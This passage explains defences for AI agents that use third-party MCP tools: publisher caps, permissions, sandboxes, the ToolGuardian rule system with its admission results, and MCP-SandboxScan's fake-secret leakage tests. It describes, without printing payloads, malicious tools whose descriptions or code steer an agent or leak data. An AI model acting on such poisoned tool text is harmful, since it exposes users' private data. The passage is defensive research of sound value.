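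A cap limits how many places one publisher can take, so it helps against a flood of entries but not against a single well-worded one. A provider who publishes only city_forecast is within even a limit of one. A cap can also exclude useful tools from honest publishers. For example, a user might need three tools from the same GitHub server to find, edit and close an issue, and a limit of two would leave one out.

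### Permissions and sandboxes

When an agent calls a tool, permissions can limit what the tool's code does. A weather tool needs to reach a weather service but not the user's private files, so the system can deny it access to those files regardless of its description. A sandbox enforces such limits by running the tool in an isolated environment. These limits can contain a payload in the code even if every scanner missed it.

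These checks do much less against a payload in the text, because a trusted tool with legitimate permissions usually does the damage. Stopping that requires rules about the agent's calls. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) uses written rules to decide whether to admit a tool and whether to allow each call. It gathers evidence from the tool's description, its requests to the operating system, its behaviour in a mock environment and its source code.

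They tested admission on only 16 tools. Eight were honest, and eight were malicious versions of real tools that kept the original descriptions.

| Evidence available to the rules | Malicious tools rejected | Honest tools rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Adding operating-system requests | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Adding behaviour in a mock environment | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
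| Adding source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

With descriptions alone, the rules rejected as many honest tools as malicious ones. Observing the tools' behaviour made the decisions much better, although the rules still restricted every honest tool they admitted. Source code exposed one more malicious tool but also led the rules to reject two honest tools with powerful functions.

The rules check each call the agent makes against the user's task and the agent's earlier actions. For example, reading database records and then updating a GitHub project can each be legitimate, but together they could expose the records. The rules gave the right answer in all 20 test scenarios. A version written as conventional code did too, but it got only 16 right after the researchers removed its checks on combinations of actions.

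Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge that they designed this small set of scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect score mainly shows that the rules work as intended, not that they would cover the situations a deployed agent encounters. The rules must also cover details such as an email's recipient, not just whether the agent may send email.

Developers can also test a tool in a sandbox before adopting it. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) puts marked fake secrets in a tool's files and settings, runs the tool and checks whether the secrets appear in output that a model would read. If the tool can run as WebAssembly, a portable program format, the sandbox gives it access only to selected files and settings and restricts the network by default. Other tools run as ordinary MCP servers, which need a separate sandbox.

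On 30 purpose-built programs, the system detected 16 of the 18 that should have triggered a finding and raised no false alarms on the other 12. Both misses involved hidden network communication. The system completed a basic scan of only 35 of 100 popular repositories, and most of the others failed to build, start or respond in time. In a deeper test of those 35, it ran 33 and found marked data in the output of 12. This does not prove that the 12 are vulnerable, because some tools are supposed to return the data they receive.

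Tan and colleagues emphasise that a scan with no findings does not prove that a tool is safe. The tool might behave differently with other inputs, or send data elsewhere without including it in the output. In 4 of the 33 repositories, the system detected signs of network activity that it had not predicted from the tools' descriptions and other metadata. Some of those descriptions may have been incomplete, but the system may also have misclassified them.

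Even a strict sandbox cannot stop a tool that runs on the provider's server from misusing information it needs for its job, such as the location in a weather request. The user can limit the loss only by controlling what the agent sends, for instance by letting it share a city but not a full address.
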